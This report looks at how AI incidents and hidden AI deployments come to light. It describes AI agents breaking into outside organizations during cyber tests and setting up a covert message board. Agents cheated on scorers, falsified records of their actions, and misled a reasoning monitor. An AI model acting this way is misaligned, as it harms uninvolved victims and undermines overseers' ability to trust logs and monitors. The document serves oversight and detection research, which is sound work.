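A few companies develop the most capable models, so one company's habits can determine what kind of case becomes known first. If five developers have equally serious problems but only one searches its logs and publishes what it finds, the first five known cases may all come from that company. An astronomical survey is less vulnerable to this because it covers far more sources and doesn't rely on them to report themselves.

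Systems at one company are often copies of a single model, so they are not independent. If the correlation between the behaviour of any two copies is ρ, then n copies provide about as much information about an average rate as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent systems. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are equivalent to about ten.

Incidents can share a cause outside the model too. All four break-ins that Anthropic found occurred in tests that were built by the same partner and mistakenly left connected to the internet. Counting them as four independent failures would exaggerate how much they show about Claude in other settings.

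Observers can run the same AI model in the same situation thousands of times, whereas astronomers cannot restart a supernova. OpenAI's replays relied on this, although random variation and imperfect reconstruction sometimes kept the model from repeating what it had done. Repeated runs can show whether a first detection came from an unusual system or from an ordinary system in an unusual situation.

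The evidence points towards the second explanation for cheating on tests. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, AISI reported in July 2026 that all five frontier models it had examined tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, at rates of 8 to 14 percent. AISI regards those rates as lower bounds. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, so their underlying behaviour was common among advanced models, though a break-in on that scale was not.

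Running many copies of a model also gives a weak monitor more chances to catch a behaviour. If a widely used model does something 500 times and a monitor has a 1 percent chance of catching each occurrence, the chance of catching at least one is more than 99 percent. This assumes that the misses are independent. If the monitor misses the behaviour because it cannot recognize it, it will miss every occurrence, no matter how many copies are running.

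## Which AI incidents were noticed first in 2026, and which were found later

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first publicly disclosed case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organization on their own, according to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. One of Anthropic's models had already done the same in January, and others did so from April, on a much smaller scale and without anyone noticing at the time. The loudest case was therefore noticed first, as the loudness rule predicts. This is weak support for the rule, because few cases are known and the news about Hugging Face led to the discovery of most of the others.

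All the incidents in the table began while OpenAI, Anthropic or an outside tester was training models or testing how well they could attack computer systems. Those running the tests had switched off some of the safeguards that released models have, to measure what the models could do.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | Delay | Size | Who noticed, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
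| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About seven months | One run by one agent | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for an outside review |
| Break-ins by three other Claude models | April onwards | July 24 | Roughly three to four months for the earliest | Six runs by single agents, against three organizations | Anthropic, in a search of stored transcripts |
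| Message board among OpenAI's agents | From May 12 | Late May | About two weeks | About 1,200 agents by mid-July | An OpenAI team, which saw an agent using it |
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | July 11–13 | Probably July 11 (Hugging Face); July 20 (OpenAI) | Less than a day; nine days | About 700 agents | Hugging Face's monitoring; OpenAI, from stolen credentials in its agents' files |
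| Attacks on OpenAI's own systems | July 9–19 | July 19 | Up to ten days | Several test runs | OpenAI, from an alert about unusual account activity |
| Actions against outsiders in a UK AISI test | July 25–28 | July 28 | Up to three days | Ten runs, 19 actions | AISI's general network monitoring |
| Attack on a real website in a test of OpenAI's models | July 29 | By August 4 | Less than a week | One website | Irregular, the company running the test |

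### Warning signs at OpenAI

The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack had been visible inside OpenAI for weeks. It began on an internal server from which agents could fetch software packages without internet access. OpenAI has since found that an agent wrote a file to this server on April 20. On May 12 another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an unplanned message board.

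By May 26, agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. Also on May 26, other agents in unrelated research used login tokens they had found online to create files on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the later attack, but it was a less conspicuous misuse of Hugging Face's services more than six weeks earlier.

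On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and found that the agents were using a server as a message board. The on-call staff did not recognize how serious this was and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents then sent so much traffic to the server that it failed late on July 4. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with the known weaknesses blocked. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and on July 8 agents reached the internet again and started a new board.

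The outage was the most noticeable sign up to that point, and it drew a strong response, but OpenAI repaired the server without addressing the agents' habit of cooperating through it. Some of the agents that built the new board came from a model that had been in training while the old board was in use.

The new board had carried more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13, or about 13,000 a day, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Despite this volume, nobody was watching the board, and OpenAI's next reported alert came on July 19. The outage had been easier to notice because companies routinely check whether their servers are running.

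Hugging Face noticed the attack much sooner. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, it ended the intrusion two days after detecting it, which suggests that detection came on July 11. When it announced the break-in on July 16, it could attribute the attack to an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

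OpenAI first responded by asking, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

The alert on July 19 concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems. Some of that day's activity came from a different unreleased model, whose agents had found keys earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies did not realize until then that they were investigating the same incident.

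OpenAI's technical report describes these events under the heading "OpenAI detected the unexpected model behavior and investigated". OpenAI did detect the activity on its own systems, but Hugging Face had detected the attack on itself about eight days earlier. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

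### The outside review of the OpenAI case

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, with access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The review by Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had figured out within hours how to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. This corrects OpenAI's simpler account, which says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

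This belief also led some agents to tamper with the record of their actions. At least 20 percent of the agents studied showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified actions, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but investigators later search the same transcripts.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. But an unaltered log could mislead if it correctly recorded a command that secretly did something else. Someone searching the logs later could have a complete record and still misread it, unless they also checked the agents' reasoning, which the agents had shown little interest in falsifying.

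### What Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Two days later Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own tests, and it had found three by the end of the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that they involved six of the 141,006 runs it searched, or about one in 23,500. (A run is one attempt by a model at a test.)

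In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In the sixth, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

None of these incidents had raised an alarm at Anthropic or Irregular, the company that built the tests. By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. The registry that hosted the malicious package had automatically removed it after about an hour, so its security systems had detected part of the attack. But an automatic filter can remove a package without anyone learning that an AI agent published it.

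The first search missed the January case. It was discovered in August because Anthropic was gathering material for METR, an outside organization that had agreed to investigate the incidents. The much larger search of 481 million transcripts came afterwards.

Understanding the cases took longer than finding them. In July Anthropic thought they were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had written that they believed their targets were simulated. Anthropic later reran parts of the transcripts with clearer signs that the internet connection was real. Mythos 5 usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from the model's stated beliefs.

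Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three cases it had studied in depth. Its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have caught two of the cases but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's claim that everything was simulated misled the monitor as well. This case worried Anthropic most, so a severe case is not always the easiest to detect.

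### What the UK institute's network monitoring caught

UK AISI's case began on July 25, during 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. Its *Incident Report* records 19 actions against real people or organizations in ten of those runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

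On July 28 AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the AI agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The agent had used Tor to hide its location from the code-sharing site GitHub and get around restrictions there. This made it conspicuous to AISI, whose monitoring treated Tor traffic as suspicious.

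General network monitoring detected the agent only because it used an unusual connection, and by then the behaviour had lasted up to three days. AISI was not watching the test itself in real time, and the same attempt over an ordinary connection might have gone on longer.

AISI's rate of unsanctioned actions is not comparable with the rate in Anthropic's first search, although it was roughly 1,900 times as high, at about one in 12 runs. AISI counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted cases where a model gained unauthorized access. AISI also deliberately provided internet access for a single difficult challenge, whereas Anthropic searched many kinds of runs, most of which may never have had a connection. Anthropic would probably have found more cases if it had counted failed attempts, but nobody knows how many.

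AISI also began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. Its October follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), instead examined why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. The researchers recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found the problem particularly prominent in Mythos 5 but saw similar results in models from other companies.

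That follow-up has its own selection effect. AISI had also recorded actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* concentrates on the most severe behaviour. This is a sensible use of investigators' time, but it means that people will come to know the extreme case much better than the milder ones.

Irregular told OpenAI of another incident, in which a configuration error gave OpenAI's models internet access and they attacked a real website. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* dates this notification to July 29, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular of its own three cases. OpenAI disclosed the incident on August 4, the day AISI published its report.

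### Loud, atypical and short-lived

The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, compared with one in each of Anthropic's runs, which made it far louder by that measure than any known earlier break-in. Up to five of the known break-ins had happened by the time Hugging Face noticed this one. If loudness made no difference, this attack would have had about a 20 percent chance of being noticed first.

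Suppose that the number of agents measures loudness, and that all five cases were equally exposed. The chance that someone would notice the largest first rises to 50 percent if the detectability exponent p is about 0.2, to 87 percent if p is 1/2, and to more than 99.9 percent if p is 3/2. The outcome is therefore some evidence that loudness helped, but it cannot show how much, because it would be unsurprising for almost any p above 0.2.

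The victims probably also differed in how likely they were to notice an intruder. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intruder there. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and other basic flaws, and a company with such flaws may also be less likely to notice an intruder. Hugging Face might have noticed even a single agent, and another company might have taken longer to notice 700. In AISI's case, most of the activity came from one agent, and the incident still came to light quickly.

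Whether the most conspicuous case came first also depends on how broadly one defines the class. Anthropic had already published milder examples of the same reckless behaviour, such as a model that searched for users' credentials during a test. OpenAI says that for about a decade it has studied models that cheat on their tasks. In the broad class of reckless or dishonest behaviour by AI models, developers found mild cases long before severe ones, but among break-ins to outside organizations, the largest was the first that anyone noticed. One would expect this difference if developers read test records closely while outsiders mainly see the effects of an attack.

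The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an atypical prototype. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents, did not intend to release it, and let only a few staff use it. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was also involved. The agents using it had reduced safeguards, and one of them reproduced part of the attack.

The situation was at least as unusual as the model. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model is known to have solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to appear there. OpenAI also found that giving agents the instructions and software from its public products could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the test more than a hundredfold.

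OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so no more than about 6 percent of them used the board. Of the 533 agents active on it during the main part of the attack, over 90 percent quickly joined in. Few agents took part, mostly because few found the board, which suggests that the attack came from ordinary systems in an unusual situation rather than from a few unusual agents.

Mythos 5 also appears to be an extreme example of a common tendency. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs at AISI. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. When Anthropic recreated its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

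Anthropic's recreation is somewhat biased against Mythos 5. Anthropic modelled the test partly on a situation in which that model had already misbehaved, and any model chosen this way would tend to look worse than the rest. UK AISI's result is better evidence because AISI designed its challenge before anyone knew how Mythos 5 would act. The two newer models show that the tendency is not limited to the first model caught. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

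There is little support for the claim that the first incident detected should be short-lived. In the first case noticed, agents had access to Hugging Face's systems for about two days, slightly longer than the Anthropic runs that people missed, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours. But this was a brief episode in a longer history, since agents had been writing to OpenAI's server since April.

After the attack, OpenAI had shut down nearly all work with the prototype's family of models by July 23, and it stopped training and running the prototype on July 25. It did this because people had detected the prototype, so the prototype's short life can't help explain why it was detected. OpenAI later found one more version from the same family and shut it down on July 29. That version was handling little traffic, so here too the busier copies were noticed first.

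### Other explanations for the order of discovery

Models became more capable throughout the year, so the largest incident was likely to be among the latest. This helps explain why an attack as large as the one on Hugging Face happened in July rather than January. It does not explain why the smaller, earlier break-ins stayed hidden, unless less capable models were also quieter, which would be a form of the loudness rule.

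Greater capability did not make behaviour steadily better or worse. Anthropic was at first somewhat reassured that its newest model in the July cases had stopped after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic reran that transcript from various points, the model usually continued attacking. The apparent trend towards safer behaviour across three cases may have been luck.

Closer watching explains much better why the discoveries clustered in July and August, although the incidents were spread over about seven months. Anthropic found all three of its cases, which dated from April onwards, within three days of OpenAI's announcement. The January case was found during the same effort. Similarly, the Lorimer burst was so strong that it gave astronomers a reason to search for weaker bursts.

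AISI's discovery fits this explanation less well, because it came from monitoring that was already in place. But UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident, introduced real-time monitoring and resumed most testing by October 1. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags something concerning. If the incidents reported from now on are smaller and more numerous, better monitoring could explain that without any change in how models behave.

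Selective disclosure may also have shaped the record. However, OpenAI did not choose which case would become public first, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack before either company knew who was responsible. This is hard to reconcile with a suspicion that Out-Law reports among some commentators, who wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the power of new models. Anthropic's cases also fit that explanation poorly, since its models had used basic techniques and the company had failed to notice the incidents for months.

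The narrow scope of the outside review is a more serious concern. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to July 13. This excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. OpenAI disclosed those events in its own report on the same day, but outsiders checked only the most conspicuous week, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of the less noticeable warning signs.

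The reviewers could describe the limits of their work, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say that nothing redacted was important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they identify, so the narrow scope is a larger limitation than the redactions.

The incidents also have only about three separate causes: OpenAI's package server, accidental internet access in Irregular's tests, and AISI's deliberate internet access. OpenAI's July 29 incident and all four of Anthropic's happened at Irregular, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a problem in the supply chain for tests. Three cases are too few to establish how often the most conspicuous incident is noticed first.

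They also come from organizations that kept detailed records and were willing to publish what they found. Anthropic encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. A developer that has not searched its records would have no old incidents to report, even if its models had behaved the same way.

The delays in the table are probably shorter than those of incidents in general, because the table can include only incidents that people have already found. If a July 2026 break-in took as long to discover as the January one, nobody would know about it until February 2027.

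## Detecting large AI deployments from outside

The large AI deployments that outsiders find first are likely to be those housed in one new building that draws tens of megawatts. The same computers spread over many ordinary buildings could stay hidden for much longer. Unauthorized work inside a well-known data centre could also stay hidden, because outsiders can see the building but not what its computers are doing. Other evidence comes from the press, social media, and AI companies, which can see how customers use their models.

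### Data centres seen from space

Epoch AI finds most data centres through company announcements, news stories, social media and its own earlier research, then checks them in satellite images. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: outdoor cooling equipment, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the site's power, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI's staff identify the type of equipment and count the units and their fans. A model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. The formula is

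IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, the staff counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document.

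Air-quality permits provide a separate check, because data centres normally need one for their diesel generators and companies often install enough generators to cover peak demand, although this is less true of the largest AI sites. Epoch AI estimated total power of 147 MW per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, using six sources that implied between 139 and 190 MW.

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It puts Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, at 946 MW, so the true figure is probably between about 680 and 1,320 MW. Epoch AI now ranks Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, slightly higher, at 1,037 MW, but the gap between the two estimates is much smaller than the possible error in either.

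Colossus 2 still ranks first by computing capacity, which researchers often measure in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s and New Carlisle 818,000. These figures are less certain than the power estimates because Epoch AI usually has to infer which chips are in a building from what its owner has bought.

The cooling model may also be less accurate at new sites than its record suggests. Its predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of the figures Epoch AI had for comparison, but Epoch AI had used some of the same data to adjust the model. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands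 of AI chips but have no obvious external cooling.

A data centre is loud and long-lived, so the transient part of Kipping's hypothesis does not apply to it. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that workers began clearing land for Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, in October 2023, and that the first building was operating by June 2025. Someone who checked the site once a month would have had about 20 chances to notice it before then. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 170 MW of IT power (about 120 to 240 MW if the same error range applies), supporting the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

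Satellite images can also show whether a building is in use. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for water vapour above the cooling towers, parked cars, and the coloured smears left by moving fan blades. None of these signs shows what the computers are doing, and Epoch AI often doesn't know which company is renting a site. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could have been running in any of these buildings without changing its appearance.

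Finding the right place to look is often harder than recognizing a data centre. The Abilene site, which Epoch AI measured at about 3.5 square kilometres, is hard to miss in an image. But Epoch AI first learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*, and it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's. A site near a famous data centre is therefore more likely to be noticed than an equally large one in a place that nobody has a reason to examine.

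On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI prioritizes large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW are missing and could together be significant. The sites in its database average about 157 MW, but this average is a poor guide to the size of a typical AI data centre.

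Outsiders know more than the public record shows. The research firm SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres with satellite images, but it sells its results to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Intelligence agencies probably know even more.

### One large site or a thousand small ones

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. The evidence comes from a program that recognizes data centres in images, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller sites.

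Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold rests on this single analysis. Four misses are also weak evidence that small sites are undetectable. A program that could recognize half of all small sites would miss all four about 6 percent of the time. However, a physical reason to expect a threshold is that the cooling equipment looks more ordinary as a site gets smaller.

| Size in H100s | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
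|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units | No distinctive feature, and the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

Suppose that one operator has a single 100 MW site, and another spreads the same total power across 1,000 sites of 0.1 MW each. An observer who can detect only sites of at least 10 MW will find the large site and none of the small ones, which is half of the computing power but only one site in 1,001. If the observer took that site as typical, they would probably conclude that AI computing takes place in a few huge buildings.

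A satellite passes over every site at about the same distance, so its detection threshold is a sharp cutoff, like a cloud host's traffic alarm. Lowering the threshold to 1 MW would not reveal any more sites, but lowering it to 0.1 MW would reveal all of them.

Sharper images alone would not make 0.1 MW a useful threshold, because too many other buildings look the same. Electricity records have the same problem. An AI site draws power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten note that millions of mid-sized commercial customers have loads similar to a steady 0.1 MW. If a search flagged all 1,000 small AI sites and 1 percent of a million ordinary customers, only about 9 percent of its 11,000 alarms would be real.

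Spreading computers across many sites makes it more likely that someone will reveal them. Every site needs chips, deliveries and maintenance, and any of the workers involved could talk. If each of the 1,000 small sites had an independent 1 percent chance of being reported, the chance of at least one report would be more than 99.99 percent. A single large site with the same 1 percent chance would probably go unreported, although its actual chance might be higher because it employs more people.

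The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, relies partly on this argument. A secret network for training AI would need tens of thousands of small sites, according to its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). MIRI expects that whistleblowers, chip tracking and inspections would expose the network, since evidence at one site could lead to the others. Following evidence from site to site works best if one organization runs the whole network. If 1,000 unrelated owners had one small site each, finding ten of them would reveal that such sites exist but not where the other 990 are.

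### How much computing power could be hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten use chip production to estimate the size of the largest possible hidden project. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. This is a rough upper limit because it assumes someone has gathered all the missing chips in one place.

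They also conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding a site at the upper end would be difficult. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. That is about a seventh of the estimated IT power of Colossus 2. The same report points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate this much electricity, so a government might be able to power such a site without the public grid.

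The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed a US-China agreement to control AI development, gives a lower estimate. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000.

The two estimates are compatible because they assume different amounts of access. Koopmanschap and Barten used ownership data that anyone can consult, whereas the AI Futures Project assumes that both governments want the agreement to work and can use chipmakers' customer records. In their summary of a podcast about the proposal, Rodriguez and Cox give a similar figure, with about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing power in large data centres that owners could declare. That is about twice the share in Epoch AI's database, but outsiders haven't necessarily found every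 site that an owner could declare.

The AI Futures Project also estimates that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The estimate holds only if the project cannot obtain new chips. Better chips and algorithms could shorten the time, because developers could then train the same AI system with less hardware.

The project would take a decade to become dangerous, and its chance of staying hidden that long depends on how likely investigators are to find it each year. If they had a 10 percent chance each year, it would have a 35 percent chance of staying hidden for ten years. With a 30 percent chance each year, that would fall to about 3 percent. Nobody has good data on the actual annual chance.

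A hidden site may be easiest to detect while its owner is building it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers an extreme case and concludes that investigators would have the best chance during construction, when the project needs specialized manufacturers and ships. Finding the finished site would be much harder, although its maintenance might give it away. A concealed site's loud phase may therefore be short, and it comes at the start of the site's life, whereas Kipping suggests that a civilization may be loudest near its end.

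Chip smuggling provides some evidence about hidden computing power. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases account for nearly 300,000, and most of those allegations remain unproven in court.

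The two largest alleged cases make up about 89 percent of that public total. In a smaller case, a broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia. Journalists have found dozens of sellers in China, many of whom handle small quantities. The research organization C4ADS (2026) identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, averaging about $270,000 each. Small shipments are therefore detectable, but they account for little of the smuggling that investigators have found so far.

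Epoch AI's estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI assumes about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. It also makes a second estimate from the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells. The two methods give about 530,000 and 700,000, which are reassuringly close, although both are very uncertain.

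A single detection rate is also misleading if large operations are easier to find. Suppose investigators detect half of the smuggling by the two largest operations but only a tenth of the rest. The smaller operations would then account for more than a third of all smuggled chips, although they make up only 11 percent of the chips in public allegations. These figures don't show where the chips are now, and many could be in data centres that satellites have already photographed.

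### What AI providers notice

Companies that provide AI models can detect misuse that never shows up in a satellite image, because they see the content and timing of their customers' requests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, succeeding in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. At its peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic's announcement at first said thousands per second, which the company corrected.)

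According to Anthropic, the attackers' sustained activity eventually led to their detection in mid-September 2025. Their individual requests had not revealed the attack, because they had divided it into tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that they were testing an organization's defences. An attacker who sent the same requests more slowly, or stopped after a day, might have gone unnoticed.

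In February 2026 Anthropic described a more dispersed kind of misuse. It accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 each, which an ordinary customer could easily have.

Anthropic connected the accounts through shared internet addresses, other technical details, and many similar prompts aimed at the same few abilities. Total volume was less important. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, but it could detect even the smaller campaign once it saw that the accounts were working together.

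These accounts resemble the thousand small sites in the earlier example. A limit on each account's use would miss nearly all of them, even if a low total across the network were enough to cause concern. Grouping accounts by shared features combines many weak signals into one that is easier to detect. A provider can do this because it holds the records for all its accounts, but it cannot connect them with accounts at another provider unless the two companies share information.

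Providers also cannot see how people use AI models that they download and run on their own computers. In autumn 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Providers could see less misuse during such a rise if attackers moved to downloaded models because providers had become better at catching them. Victims' reports can mislead too, because an attack by an AI agent can look much like one by a person using ordinary software. The number of attacks attributed to AI could therefore rise partly because investigators have started to look for it.

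### What the press and social media record

Incident databases measure publicity more directly than the scale of a deployment. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so an incident that stayed in the news for a month could produce seven or eight entries, while one covered for a single day would produce one. Counting entries therefore exaggerates the share of incidents that lead to lawsuits, official inquiries or long arguments.

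The OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database are also biased towards AI products that the public uses. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a day and does something alarming in one in a million of them. If one in every 1,000 affected users posts about it, that produces about one public report a day. A company's internal agents might do the same thing far more often without producing any public reports, because the only witnesses are employees who have agreed to keep the company's work confidential.

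*Scheming in the wild*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's study of posts on X, could have a similar bias. Such posts can reveal behaviour that developers have not disclosed, and others can check a post that includes the full conversation. But several users may describe the same fault, and some may mistake an ordinary error for deliberate deception. A developer's logs could settle many of these cases, but outsiders rarely have access to them.

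A rise in such posts is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the number of people using AI agents doubled, and users also became twice as likely to post about odd behaviour, reports would quadruple without any change in the agents. Comparing reports of scheming with complaints about ordinary errors in the same products partly addresses this problem. If both rise at the same rate, the cause is probably more users or more posting. If reports of scheming rise much faster, the agents may have changed, although news coverage of scheming could have the same effect.

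A large deployment can escape all of these methods. For example, a company might run thousands of agents on its own model, in a data centre that Epoch AI has already catalogued, without affecting anyone outside. The building would look the same as before, no other provider would handle the traffic, and no victim would complain. An outsider would probably learn of it only from an employee, an inspector with access to the company's records, or the company itself.

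## Detecting a jump in capability early

A jump in AI capability usually happens inside one company. Outsiders cannot see it at first, and the company may need months to distinguish it from chance. To recognize a capability spike, an observer needs a fitted trend to compare new scores with. The size of a departure from that trend is

(measured score − score predicted by the earlier trend) ÷ standard error of the difference

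If errors follow a normal distribution, a score will exceed the prediction by at least two standard errors about once in 44 tries by chance.

A jump in capability can be a single model that scores far above the trend line, or a trend line that becomes steeper. One precise result can reveal an exceptional model, but a steeper line takes longer to recognize because it starts close to the old one.

### Two measures of general capability

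Individual benchmarks rarely stay useful for long enough to show a trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines scores from 41 of them, according to Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

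A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Some models were tested on several benchmarks, which links those benchmarks and lets the method compare two models that were never tested on the same one. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the roughly straight line they found over time was not built into the method. The unit is arbitrary, so a model with twice the score of another is not twice as capable.

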